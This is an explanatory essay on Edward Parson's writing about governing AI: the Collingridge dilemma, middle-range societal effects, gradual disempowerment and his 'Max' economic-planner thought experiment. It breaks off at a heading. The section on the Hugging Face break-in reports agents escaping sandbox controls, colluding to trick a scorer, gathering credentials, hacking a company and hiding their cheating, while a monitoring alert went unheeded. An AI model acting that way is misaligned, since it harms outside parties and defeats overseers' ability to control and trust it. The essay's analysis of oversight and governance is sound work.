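# Edward A. Parson on governing transformative AI and its long-term effects on society

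## Why does Parson think AI is hard for existing law and regulation to govern?

Edward A. (Ted) Parson is a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies how governments handle the risks of new technology. Most of his work has been on the ozone layer, climate change, and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). His faculty profile, UCLA Law's *Edward A. Parson*, lists a Harvard doctorate from 1992 and includes both artificial intelligence and geoengineering among the disruptive technologies he works on. He joined UCLA in 2012, according to Legal Planet's *Profs William Boyd and Alex Wang Join Prof Ted Parson* (2021). He has held policy and advisory posts with the US and Canadian governments and was an environmental activist and a musician before his academic career, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'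 *Edward Parson*.

Parson's main papers on AI, several of them co-authored, came out of AI PULSE, a project that he and his colleague Richard Re oversaw with a gift from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. AI PULSE was part of UCLA's Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE), which dates from 2009. The program held a workshop called "AI in Strategic Context" in May 2018, and the following March UCLA Law (2019) announced a publishing platform, which opened with eight pieces from the workshop. Parson's papers date from 2019 and 2020, so they describe AI as it stood well before today's systems. Their reasoning is older and comes from environmental regulation.

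### The Collingridge dilemma, and Parson's revision of it

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem now named after him. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well, because the harms only show up once people have built products with it, sold them widely and adjusted their habits around them. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users have an interest in keeping the technology, and they resist control.

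Parson (2016) argued in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the Collingridge dilemma is plainly wrong if taken literally, because it would mean that regulators always fail. He accepted that the tension it describes is real and common, but he examined its knowledge conditions and control conditions separately. Knowledge conditions concern whether society understands what a risk is, which activities affect it, and how. Control conditions concern whether society can act on that understanding, which takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and enough political support.

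Collingridge's timeline is only one way the two conditions can fail to occur together. Parson also cites work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters on fisheries, where nobody is sure how large a catch the stock can sustain and political pressure keeps resolving the doubt in favour of fishing more. Separating the conditions lets us ask which is weak in a given case and whether strength in the other can make up for it. Parson thinks it often can, and in most of his examples of success, it did.

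### Where regulation has worked

Some new technologies cause familiar kinds of harm. A new engine may be hard to understand, but its exhaust is a mix of known gases, and chemists know where they go and what they do. As Parson puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators still act late in such cases. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up, and people who want controls tend to fail in their first attempt or two. They do better later, as the number of cars grows and engineers show that cleaner ones are affordable. Parson puts most of the environmental and safety successes of the previous forty years in this group. He adds that regulating late only works if nature doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime.

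Civil aviation, by contrast, became safe through strong control despite weak knowledge. The system is too complex for anyone to calculate every way it might fail, and serious crashes are too rare for people to learn much from them directly. But designers build in several layers of backup, competent organisations run highly standardised equipment and track their minor failures closely, and no real political constituency wants less safe planes. Fatal accidents had been declining for decades when Parson wrote.

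He makes the same case for nuclear power, which Collingridge had regarded as the worst example of his dilemma. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and Parson uses an estimate that about 4,000 more would later die of cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson imagines the United States replacing its coal plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators. On those figures, the country could have three Chernobyls a year and still save about a thousand lives annually. The comparison counts only deaths, not abandoned towns and farmland. Parson concedes that a few decades of low casualties may be too short a record for judging rare catastrophes, and that nuclear waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remained serious problems.

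His remaining group of successes, which he offers more tentatively, concerns dangers that arise from scientific research itself. In the early 1970s biologists began to splice DNA from different organisms, and some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically. Others thought the fear groundless, and there was no way to settle the matter at the time. Researchers observed a moratorium while they assessed the risk, then carried on under stricter laboratory rules. Funding gives governments influence over research that they lack over products already on sale, and the scientists involved formed a small enough community to argue the question out. Nothing terrible happened, which Parson says may reflect good management, or may mean that humanity took a gamble and was lucky.

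### Where it has struggled

Parson has written a book about one example, the ozone layer. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons for decades, and almost everyone thought they were harmless, when Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that chlorine from these chemicals destroys ozone in the stratosphere. A newly discovered mechanism makes both conditions harder to meet. Scientists have honest doubts about it, companies with money at stake promote doubts of their own, and outsiders struggle to tell the two apart. Regulators may also need powers that no existing statute gives them. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

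Other risks are hard to control because they depend on how people use a technology. A smartphone is harmless on the passenger seat but dangerous in a driver's hand. An engineer can't identify that risk by examining the device, and a rule against the device would also restrict its harmless uses. Efforts at control therefore shift from the technology to people's behaviour, where enforcement is scattered and conflicts with personal liberty. Parson points to the history of firearms regulation to show how difficult this is.

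Parson puts AI in his last group, which he calls weakly defined technologies, along with genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, cloning, nanotechnology, climate engineering and, to a degree, "fracking". Each name has come to cover a loose set of methods and aims that differ widely in risk. Public debate is then about the name, which hides those differences, and it polarises or turns into quarrels over definitions. Legislators who write rules around the name are likely to cover some low-risk activities and miss some high-risk ones. Even a rule that fits when it passes may not fit for long, because developers can change their work in small steps until it falls just outside the rule. Parson's example is cloning and stem-cell research, where scientists easily got round clumsy legislative bans.

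Parson did not analyse AI as a case in 2016. He only listed it, then named it again among the fields whose advances he expected to produce more of the risks that are hard to govern. He also said that his groups overlap, and that a weakly defined technology may simply be an extreme instance of one whose risks depend on human behaviour. Even so, his classification suggests that AI is hard to govern for two reasons. People cannot predict its harms, because these depend on uses nobody has thought of yet, and they cannot easily identify what the law should regulate.

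### Why AI might be worse than the others

Parson returned to the subject three years later with Richard Re, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, all then at UCLA. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), they argued that AI would probably be harder to govern than even other fast-moving and contentious technologies, because it is weakly defined, it is foundational, and much of it is opaque. They expected all three reasons to last.

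The argument that AI is hard to define carries over from 2016, with more attention to its legal side. A legislature that sets up a regulator has to state what the regulator may regulate. This is hard with AI, which draws on methods from several older fields and has no clear boundary. A statute covering all software that makes predictions from data would include spam filters and weather forecasts. If the statute covered only deep neural networks, the layered models behind most recent progress, a lender could discriminate using a simpler statistical method without falling under it.

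The four use "foundational" to mean that AI changes other technologies, much as the steam engine and electricity did. They mention computational biology and neuroscience, and raise the possibility that AI-assisted research could transform several sciences quickly. They say this makes the range of applications vast and the effects uncertain, but don't explain further how it affects regulation. One difficulty is that governments mostly divide regulation by sector, with separate agencies for medicines, aircraft and banks, so no single agency is responsible for a technology that changes all these sectors together. And if AI speeds up drug discovery, the medicines regulator has a problem even if it never examines AI software.

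Of the reasons given in the 2016 article, opacity has the least precedent. Many prominent systems rely on deep learning or on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and even experts find it hard to explain how these systems produce their outputs. After an air crash, investigators can usually trace the failure to a part or a procedure, and then require everyone to fix it. If nobody can explain why a model rejected a loan or misread a scan, there is no equivalent part to fix, and a regulator can only test outputs and hope the tests resemble real use. Regulators are therefore uncertain both about how people will use the system and about how it works.

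Parson and colleagues rely on two researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who had compared the field to alchemy. They also cite a dissent by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and early work on interpretability, which tries to see what goes on inside a network. Of their three reasons, opacity seems the most likely to have a technical solution, while it is harder to imagine an invention that would give AI a clear boundary.

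### Why the firms cannot handle it themselves

The four take fairly seriously the view that the companies building AI understand it best and should manage its effects. They expect the first effects of most AI products to be beneficial, since people buy them voluntarily. They also don't treat disruption as harmful by definition, because society may gain when a business loses out to a better competitor, even though the business suffers.

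Their doubt is about larger changes, whose effects spread beyond buyer and seller to people who never agreed to anything, and touch political and ethical values that prices don't reflect. Many uses of AI will also be outside markets, in courts or government offices, where there is no reason to assume that self-interested choices produce a public benefit. Even a developer who cares about these problems may lack the "scale of view, knowledge, or authority" to deal with them.

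One of the paper's own examples, the targeting of political messages, shows that those shortcomings are separate. A company selling a targeting tool can see whether it works for each client, but not what happens to an election when every campaign and several foreign governments are using similar tools, and it may not know how voters come to distrust what they read. Even if it did know, it would have no power over its competitors and no mandate from voters to decide how much persuasion a democracy can stand. The four concentrated on effects between today's AI harms and threats to human survival. They conclude that effects on this scale need some larger apparatus, whether state regulation or collaboration among governments, firms and other bodies.

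A strength of the argument is that it doesn't require firms to be greedy, because an entirely well-meaning company would have the same blind spots. Parson and colleagues in fact describe the leading AI companies as unusual in being rich enough to fund speculative research and dependent on scarce staff with their own ambitions, and they say the Chinese companies are under varying degrees of state influence.

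### A test case: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

If Parson is right that AI is weakly defined, a law against dangerous AI should have trouble specifying what it covers. A US bill from September 2026 gives some indication of whether this happens. Parson's papers came years before the bill, so the present author is the one applying his argument to it.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders's office described the target as "machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law.

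The first difficulty is defining the central term, superintelligence. In a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the threshold as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That may be a reporter's shorthand, but under that wording a system that equals people at most tasks would escape the ban that "match or exceed" imposes, unless it met some other test.

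The sharper dispute is about the bill's other test, a list of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. Del Schlangen set out the critics' case in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait listed is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built.

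The sponsors describe something more limited. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The precursor traits he highlighted were the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

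Casar and Schlangen could both be right, since a law can ban the best models and leave most AI alone. Schlangen is probably right about the best models, given the wording he quotes. A press release proves little about what a court would decide, but there is other evidence. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), noted that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The agents' behavior looks much like deceiving humans, which is one of the listed traits.

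People disagree about whether this makes the bill over-inclusive, which for Parson means reaching beyond the actual risk. Sanders argues that AI companies admit to losing control of their products and should not be making more advanced ones. For someone who agrees, the law is meant to catch the current models. Schlangen objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Much of the apparent dispute over definitions is therefore about how dangerous present AI is, and better drafting would not settle it. Not all the critics reject regulation. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and would consider a pause of some years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

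Parson's diagnosis applies best to the detailed wording. Phrases such as "can easily be modified" and "could lead to" seem meant to prevent evasion. Without them, a developer could stop just short of the forbidden threshold, much as researchers sidestepped the cloning bans. But they also extend the threshold to systems that few people would call superintelligent, which the drafters accepted rather than risk covering too little.

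This doesn't mean Parson sides with the critics. In his 2016 article, he favours some over-control as a precaution when stakes are high and knowledge is poor, provided that regulators can loosen the rules later. The new department's power to write safety rules partly meets that condition, but a permanent ban in a statute does not. The bill also avoids part of the problem he described because it prohibits listed capabilities rather than everything called AI, though terms such as "greatly accelerate" are still vague.

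In an interview released in November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. This bill would drop several of the disputed traits, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. By Schlangen's count, the term occurs once in the September bill, which doesn't define it.

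## What lies between today's AI harms and threats to human survival?

In their 2019 paper, Parson and colleagues observed that most writing on AI and society fell into two clusters. The larger one concerned issues raised by products already in use or nearly ready, such as who pays when a driverless car hits someone, whether software that screens job applicants is biased, and what happens to privacy when companies pool their data. The other concerned existential risk, the danger that a future AI much more capable than people could end human life or take away humanity's power over its own future. Few people were studying the effects that might come in between.

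The risk researcher Seth Baum had also noticed the split, and divided AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018). Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, who had just run a summer institute on AI and society in Edmonton, attributed the split to academic habits in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019), though they admit that their explanation is a little glib. In their account, philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation, so they focus on the far future, where they can assume a superintelligent machine and deduce the consequences. Most other scholars want data, which exist only for the present and the past. Neither approach suits the middle range, which lacks both a clean set of assumptions and a record to examine.

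Parson and his three UCLA co-authors stress that both clusters are important, and say they wanted to add something because good people were already working on both. They also acknowledge that some topics, such as job losses and autonomous weapons, already extended into the gap. In their abstract, though, they suggest that middle-range effects may matter most, given their likelihood, their size and how much early action could change them. They give no estimates to support that ranking, but their case for studying the middle range requires only that it be important and neglected.

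### From one doctor to a whole health service

The boundary between the near term and the middle range depends on scale and scope. Today's AI mostly fits into decisions that existing actors already make, whether they are individuals such as drivers and pharmacists or organizations that the law treats as single actors, such as companies and courts. The 2019 paper treats this as an accident of history, since firms begin by selling AI to existing customers. In the middle range, AI no longer fits this pattern. It might do an existing actor's job at a scale that changes the job's effects, do what only markets or other large networks do now, or do something that nobody does.

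In *Max*, Parson (2020) mentions AI "running" Britain's National Health Service as an example but doesn't develop it. The example could begin with software that advises one hospital doctor about scans. The doctor can overrule it, the hospital employs the doctor, and a patient who is harmed knows whom to complain about.

If every doctor in the country followed the same software, it would do the same job it did for one doctor, but its effects would be different. When doctors decide for themselves, one may be hasty and another overcautious, so their mistakes partly balance out. If they all followed software that was slightly overcautious, thousands more patients would have surgery they didn't need, all at once.

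Suppose next that it also decides where nurses work, which drugs to buy and who waits. Today, the wait for a new hip in Leeds results from many separate choices by patients, family doctors, managers and ministers, and nobody sets it. An AI running the service would set it. It might also forecast the health of every person in the country and rearrange the whole service each morning to match, which no official or committee does today.

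Navigation apps are a real example on a smaller scale. An app is designed to minimise an individual driver's travel time. A shortcut through side streets is harmless when one driver takes it, but when large numbers of drivers took the same shortcuts, traffic rose in residential neighbourhoods. Street planners knew this problem well, but according to Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, people didn't connect it with the apps until it happened.

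They draw a wider lesson from this. Institutions often serve purposes outside their official mission, as when an army gives poor teenagers training and a route into better jobs. Automation usually requires someone to write down an objective function, the measure the system is built to maximise, and it is easy to leave out the unofficial purposes. An AI that runs a health service to cut waiting times might close a small hospital that a town values for reasons that aren't part of the AI's objective.

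### Five ways it could happen

Parson and colleagues outline five mechanisms and say they could easily have found more. In one, AI might coordinate production across far more of the economy than any single company does. Parson later considered the extreme case of this idea, an imaginary AI called Max that corrects prices everywhere.

AI might also take over some of the work of legislatures, government offices, courts or elections, which would affect people's legal rights as well as the quality and cost of public services. A benefits office could make more accurate decisions and still wrong a claimant who never got a chance to argue their case. One group at the Edmonton institute looked at policy analysts, who advise ministers. The group thought AI could do much of the gathering and summarising of public information, with people checking the results, but that other parts of the job depend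 on the relationship between adviser and minister.

AI could also change society through competition. A company or state with better AI might quickly overtake its rivals, which could change what power consists of as well as who has it. The paper also predicts stronger tools for influencing people and cites the targeted political messages of 2016 as an early sign. These tools could serve good or bad purposes. A system that persuades people to exercise could be adapted to persuade them to obey, and the paper lists psychotherapy, new religions and cults among the possibilities.

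The last and vaguest mechanism is that AI might change what people believe about themselves, including beliefs that democracy and markets depend on. The four don't name particular beliefs, but one might be that voters and shoppers make up their own minds. AI could make that belief false by manipulating people, or convince them it is false when it is still true, for instance by filling public life with realistic fakes. Either way, people would have less reason to accept the result of an election.

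The authors don't assume that all this will be mostly harmful. They see clear prospects of large benefits in medical diagnosis, scientific research and environmental protection. They also treat voluntary purchases as evidence of benefit, but qualify this because people misjudge their own interests and sellers manipulate them. The qualification matters more in the middle range than they acknowledge, because if AI becomes very good at shaping what people want, what people buy will be weak evidence that they are better off.

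### Who would answer for it

Since nobody can observe the middle range yet, the four propose to study the decisions to develop an AI capability, train and test it, and deploy it for some purpose. People and organisations that exist now make those decisions, and researchers can investigate their motives, which include political advantage, fame, the pleasure of solving a hard technical problem, and malice, as well as profit. Someone who examined only the algorithms would learn little about harms that a developer or user intends.

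Studying middle-range AI through identifiable actors seems a little odd if, by definition, it does things that no identifiable actor does. The reason for doing so must be that somebody still decides to build the system and switch it on, even when nobody makes the decisions it produces.

The paper doesn't develop the legal consequences, but some seem to follow. Courts look for a person or legal entity that did something wrong. A patient who sues over a misread scan can point to the doctor or the hospital. If an AI moves a surgical team from one city to another and a patient dies waiting, every doctor may have behaved properly, and the death results from a trade-off across millions of people. Existing negligence law would probably not handle that claim well.

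On the other hand, nobody answers for waiting lists in that sense now. Parson thinks bringing such outcomes under unified control might possibly allow explanation and accountability. People would have chosen the objective function and approved the system. A legislature could make them answerable for the results, but it would probably have to create that duty deliberately.

Experts disagree about who should bear responsibility for the loss of human agency. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant held users primarily responsible because so much depends on their judgement when they delegate. Another chose the developers of general-purpose AI because they set the objectives and constraints.

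### Is scale a usable boundary?

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) considers the 2019 definition reasonable for studying governance but doubts both of its boundaries. He writes that AI was arguably already operating on a large scale, and that there may be no clear step up from the near term to the medium term.

That objection has grown stronger. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. The researchers found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and some users appeared to follow them word for word. Each conversation looks like a near-term matter between one person and one product, but no human adviser has had so many clients. On the 2019 test, giving advice is an existing role now performed at a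 scale that may well change its effects, so part of the middle range has probably arrived.

Baum prefers different boundaries. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and the medium term as the period between. He wanted a period that presentists and futurists could both care about, and found mixed support that one exists. Governance institutions were the strongest example because they last. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent members it acquired after the Second World War, and bodies set up to govern today's AI might likewise still exist when much more capable systems arrive.

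His definition is easier to apply to a particular machine, but under it the medium term ends when AI reaches human level, whatever people are doing with it. Parson's category would continue for as long as people stayed in control, so its limits depend on what "control" means. For a lawyer, Parson's category still seems more useful, since a health service run by AI raises much the same questions however clever the AI is.

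### Losing influence without losing control

Middle-range AI differs from AI that poses an existential risk in that it does not direct itself, and people still control its development and use to a substantial degree. Parson and colleagues concede that the extent of control in a given application "may be ambiguous, and the details matter a lot." Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte also qualify the claim, writing "(mostly) under human control". A year later Parson called the distinction relatively simple, but added a footnote doubting whether anything in so complex a system is really under control.

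One of the Edmonton groups tried to define "meaningful human control" for weapons, aviation and medicine. They soon decided they first had to ask why people want such control. More human control can help when something unexpected happens, and it may be necessary if someone is to be responsible. It can also make a system worse, because people are careless and make mistakes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and people's influence as voters and consumers may weaken with it.

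This process does not require any AI to disobey. Each manager or minister chooses to delegate something, usually for a sensible reason, and could in principle take it back. The process might count as middle-range by the 2019 test, but Kulveit and colleagues call the result existential because humanity would have permanently lost its say over its future.

Parson recognized this. In the closing pages of *Max*, he warns that AI could keep concentrating power in the hands of the people who control it, and that this might end in an "incremental loss of human welfare, agency, and hope." But in his version some people win, and breaking up the dominant companies might help. It would help much less if a thousand competing companies had all handed their decisions to AI because their rivals had.

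*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more strictly, as people losing meaningful influence with no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI does not qualify, nor does delegation that people can still reverse. Formal authority does not rule out disempowerment, since officials might keep their titles and signatures after losing real influence. Whether people can still take decisions back seems a better dividing line than whether they are nominally in charge. But they may not find out whether they can until they try, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

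Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of such a slide treat technology as the cause of events and people as passive. In the two he examines most closely, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback increases the danger and society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the technology arrives. The September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence seems to be an example.

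Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, and his view fits Parson's emphasis on people's decisions. But it doesn't fully answer the argument, because protest and voting work only while governments need to listen, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. One participant in the survey of 272 experts gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if current practice continues, and 5 percent with practical countermeasures, partly because of gradual disempowerment. Although this is one person's guess, the estimated risk is not negligible.

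### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident that Sanders cited in support of his bill also raises the question of where today's AI harms end and threats to human survival begin. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through channels the company had not authorised, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed."

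Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

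People at OpenAI had built these agents, given them their tasks and started the test, and the company began shutting the runs down once it understood what was happening. In between, the agents picked targets that nobody had given them. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group, which weakens the argument that they had no independent will because they were still pursuing a score OpenAI had set. The 2019 definition assumes that human control and the absence of self-direction go together, but they did not for about two weeks in July.

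OpenAI's power to stop the agents was also of little use while its staff didn't know they needed to. One internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27. In Parson's 2016 terms, the company met the control conditions reasonably well but failed on the knowledge conditions.

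The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. So AI can escape human control for a time without threatening anyone's survival, while gradual disempowerment could be a permanent catastrophe even if people remain formally in charge throughout. Whether AI is under human control still affects how harm comes about, but it no longer separates moderate dangers from existential ones, and may never have done so.

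The incident fits the other half of the 2019 approach better. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte reported that the Edmonton discussions raised the question of whether responsibility always passes back to the human designer, however many intermediate goals an AI generates for itself. Here it plausibly does, because people made specific decisions that can be examined, such as running the tests with reduced safeguards and resuming them after the July outage. A health service might face the reverse problem, in which everyone could see what its AI was doing but nobody could switch it off without stopping treatment.

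## Could an AI correct the failures of markets without becoming a tyrant?

In *Max*, which he calls a thought experiment, Parson works through one middle-range application in detail, an imaginary AI named Max that runs a whole economy. He began with no view on whether such an AI would be good for people, and concluded that it could be good or bad, depending on details he hadn't settled. In the abstract he posted online, he describes his discussion of the risks as "highly preliminary and tentative."

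Max has unlimited computing power, which lets Parson set aside the argument about computers. Its data is limited, because those who supply it may prefer to hide or falsify it. Goods are still scarce, partly because materials are limited and partly because people want things that factories can't make more of, such as status, so there is still money. People spend it as they like, because Parson thinks this freedom matters too much to give up and because Max may only be able to learn what they want by watching what they choose. Fewer people work than today, but enough do that their pay and treatment still matter. Firms still exist, and Max deals with them from outside.

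### A century of argument about planning

Economists have long disagreed about whether a planner could do what a market does. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real prices for them, so planners couldn't tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or a tractor. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and change all the time. Parson illustrates this with a shop that sells day-old muffins at half price. In his last reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy.

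Parson thinks neither side could win, because both were guessing about future technology. By 2020 he saw reason to reopen the question because AI had improved, data had become plentiful, and companies such as Amazon were using algorithms to plan very large operations internally.

### Three versions of Max

The simplest design, Quantity Max, assigns each firm its inputs and the amount it must produce. Soviet planners tried the same thing with less computing power. Parson rejects it because managers have interests of their own. If Max orders a factory to make 10,000 pairs of boots, the manager can meet the order with thin soles, sell some of the leather on the side and bully the staff into finishing early. Max could write tighter instructions, but if they covered everything there would be no point in having a manager. More computing power doesn't help, because managers would still have their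 own interests and could still hide things from Max.

Price Max sets the price of everything, including wages, and leaves firms to run themselves. The boot factory now gains by wasting less leather and making better boots, provided Max lets it keep enough of the profit. But to price boots correctly, Max has to know how every factory works, what else people could do with the leather, and how much they want boots. In a market, ordinary buying and selling reveals that information. Price Max would have to reconstruct it, and if it succeeded perfectly, it would arrive at the prices the market had already produced. Parson compares Price Max to the character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

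Parson prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy before they commit. Pigovian taxes and subsidies make prices reflect externalities, which are costs and benefits to people outside the deal. To a shopper, this would look like a sales tax that varied by product and was sometimes negative.

Max would also limit rents, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Firms often get rents because they lack competitors. Regulators already limit what some water and power companies can earn, and Max would do the same to any firm with large rents.

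### A worked example

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a product that costs the seller $70 to make, and making it does $20 of harm to people near the factory. The buyer and seller have $30 of gain to share, so they trade, though society as a whole gains only $10. If Max adds a $20 tax, the seller needs at least $90 to cover the production cost and the tax. The buyer will still pay up to $100, so the trade still goes ahead.

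If the harm is $40, the trade leaves society $10 worse off. With a $40 tax, the seller needs $110, which the buyer won't pay, so the trade doesn't happen.

Max could also raise money for the government. In the $20 case, the buyer and seller have $10 of surplus left after the tax. If Max took 40 percent of that, or $4, they would still be $6 better off by trading. A buyer who valued the good at $92 would leave a surplus of only $2, and Max would take 80 cents. An ordinary flat tax of $4 would have prevented that sale. Economists call the value of such lost trades deadweight loss, and Parson suggests that a tax on the surplus alone could avoid it completely.

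The surplus tax is less convincing than the tax on harm. Max has to know the true values, $100 and $70, and both sides have good reason to hide them. A buyer who convinced Max they would pay only $91 would cut the tax from $4 to 40 cents.

It may also discourage decisions made long before the sale. Suppose the seller could cut the cost of production from $70 to $60 by spending $7 a unit on research. Society would gain $3 a unit. But Max would take $4 of the $10 saving, leaving the seller at most $6, so the seller wouldn't do the research unless Max knew about the $7 and deducted it. Parson does say that his result needs additional assumptions, but it is a large assumption that Max would know about such spending and deduct it.

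### Can anyone know enough?

Market economists have attacked Max by name. In Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, which first ran in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke argue that prices form only when people with something to lose bid against each other, so they don't exist beforehand for a computer to collect. They add that AI has data only about the past, while entrepreneurs bet on things nobody has tried.

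That is a strong argument against Price Max, but it mostly doesn't apply to Pigovian Max, under which people still bid with their own money and Max starts from the price they reach. Tupy and Boettke describe this design correctly at the start of their article but spend most of it on planners who would replace prices altogether.

According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 although the company's own surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. A planner relying on those surveys would not have ordered it. Under Pigovian Max, Morita could sell the Walkman without waiting for an order, and Max would add a tax for the harm done by making it.

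Once it sold well, Sony would briefly have the market to itself, and its profits would look like a rent. If ten companies each spent $10 million on a new idea, and nine lost everything while the tenth took in $150 million, the winner would seem to be overcharging. Yet the ten together would have made a profit of only $50 million on the $100 million they spent. If Max limited the winner to a normal return on its own $10 million, no sensible company would try the next idea.

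Parson accepts that the line between a rent and a fair return depends partly on risk, and that Max may see it imperfectly. He would support inventors in other ways, such as prizes, wages or a premium each time someone uses their work. He says Max might even be able to judge what an innovation is worth to society. The critics would reply that nobody can know this in advance, though awarding a prize after the Walkman had sold would require much less foresight.

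They also stress tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. Even the AI company Thinking Machines has cited Hayek to argue against pooling such knowledge in a central intelligence, according to a newspaper report quoted in DBx (2026).

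Parson assumed that better sensors, penalties for falsification and disclosure rules that reward honesty would keep the problem manageable, and called this "a contestable assumption." *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) has since given him some support, arguing that AI increasingly turns tacit knowledge into data that a head office can use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the early example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose computer system in the 1980s told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They concede that people keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, but expect it to shrink.

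Planning cookie production is easier than planning an economy, though. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning works inside a company only because there are market prices outside it. This weakens one of Parson's main pieces of evidence, Amazon's internal planning, which he takes as a sign that the data for running production exist. Amazon can look up the price of a lorry, and so could Pigovian Max, but Price Max would have to work it out from scratch.

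Simulations haven't settled the matter. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulated planner did better than two simple rules for running firms. Real firms don't follow those rules, however, and the paper concludes that the result does not refute Hayek's argument.

Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that the economy will become more complex as computers improve, because firms and households will have AIs of their own. Price Max would have to predict what all those AIs do. Pigovian Max could mostly watch the prices they agree on. But Parson worries that traders who know an adjustment is coming might manipulate those prices, and their AIs would probably be good at it. Investors may also hold back if they can't foresee their taxes. Parson would have Max phase in large changes, for instance after scientists discover that a common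 chemical is dangerous.

### The price of harm

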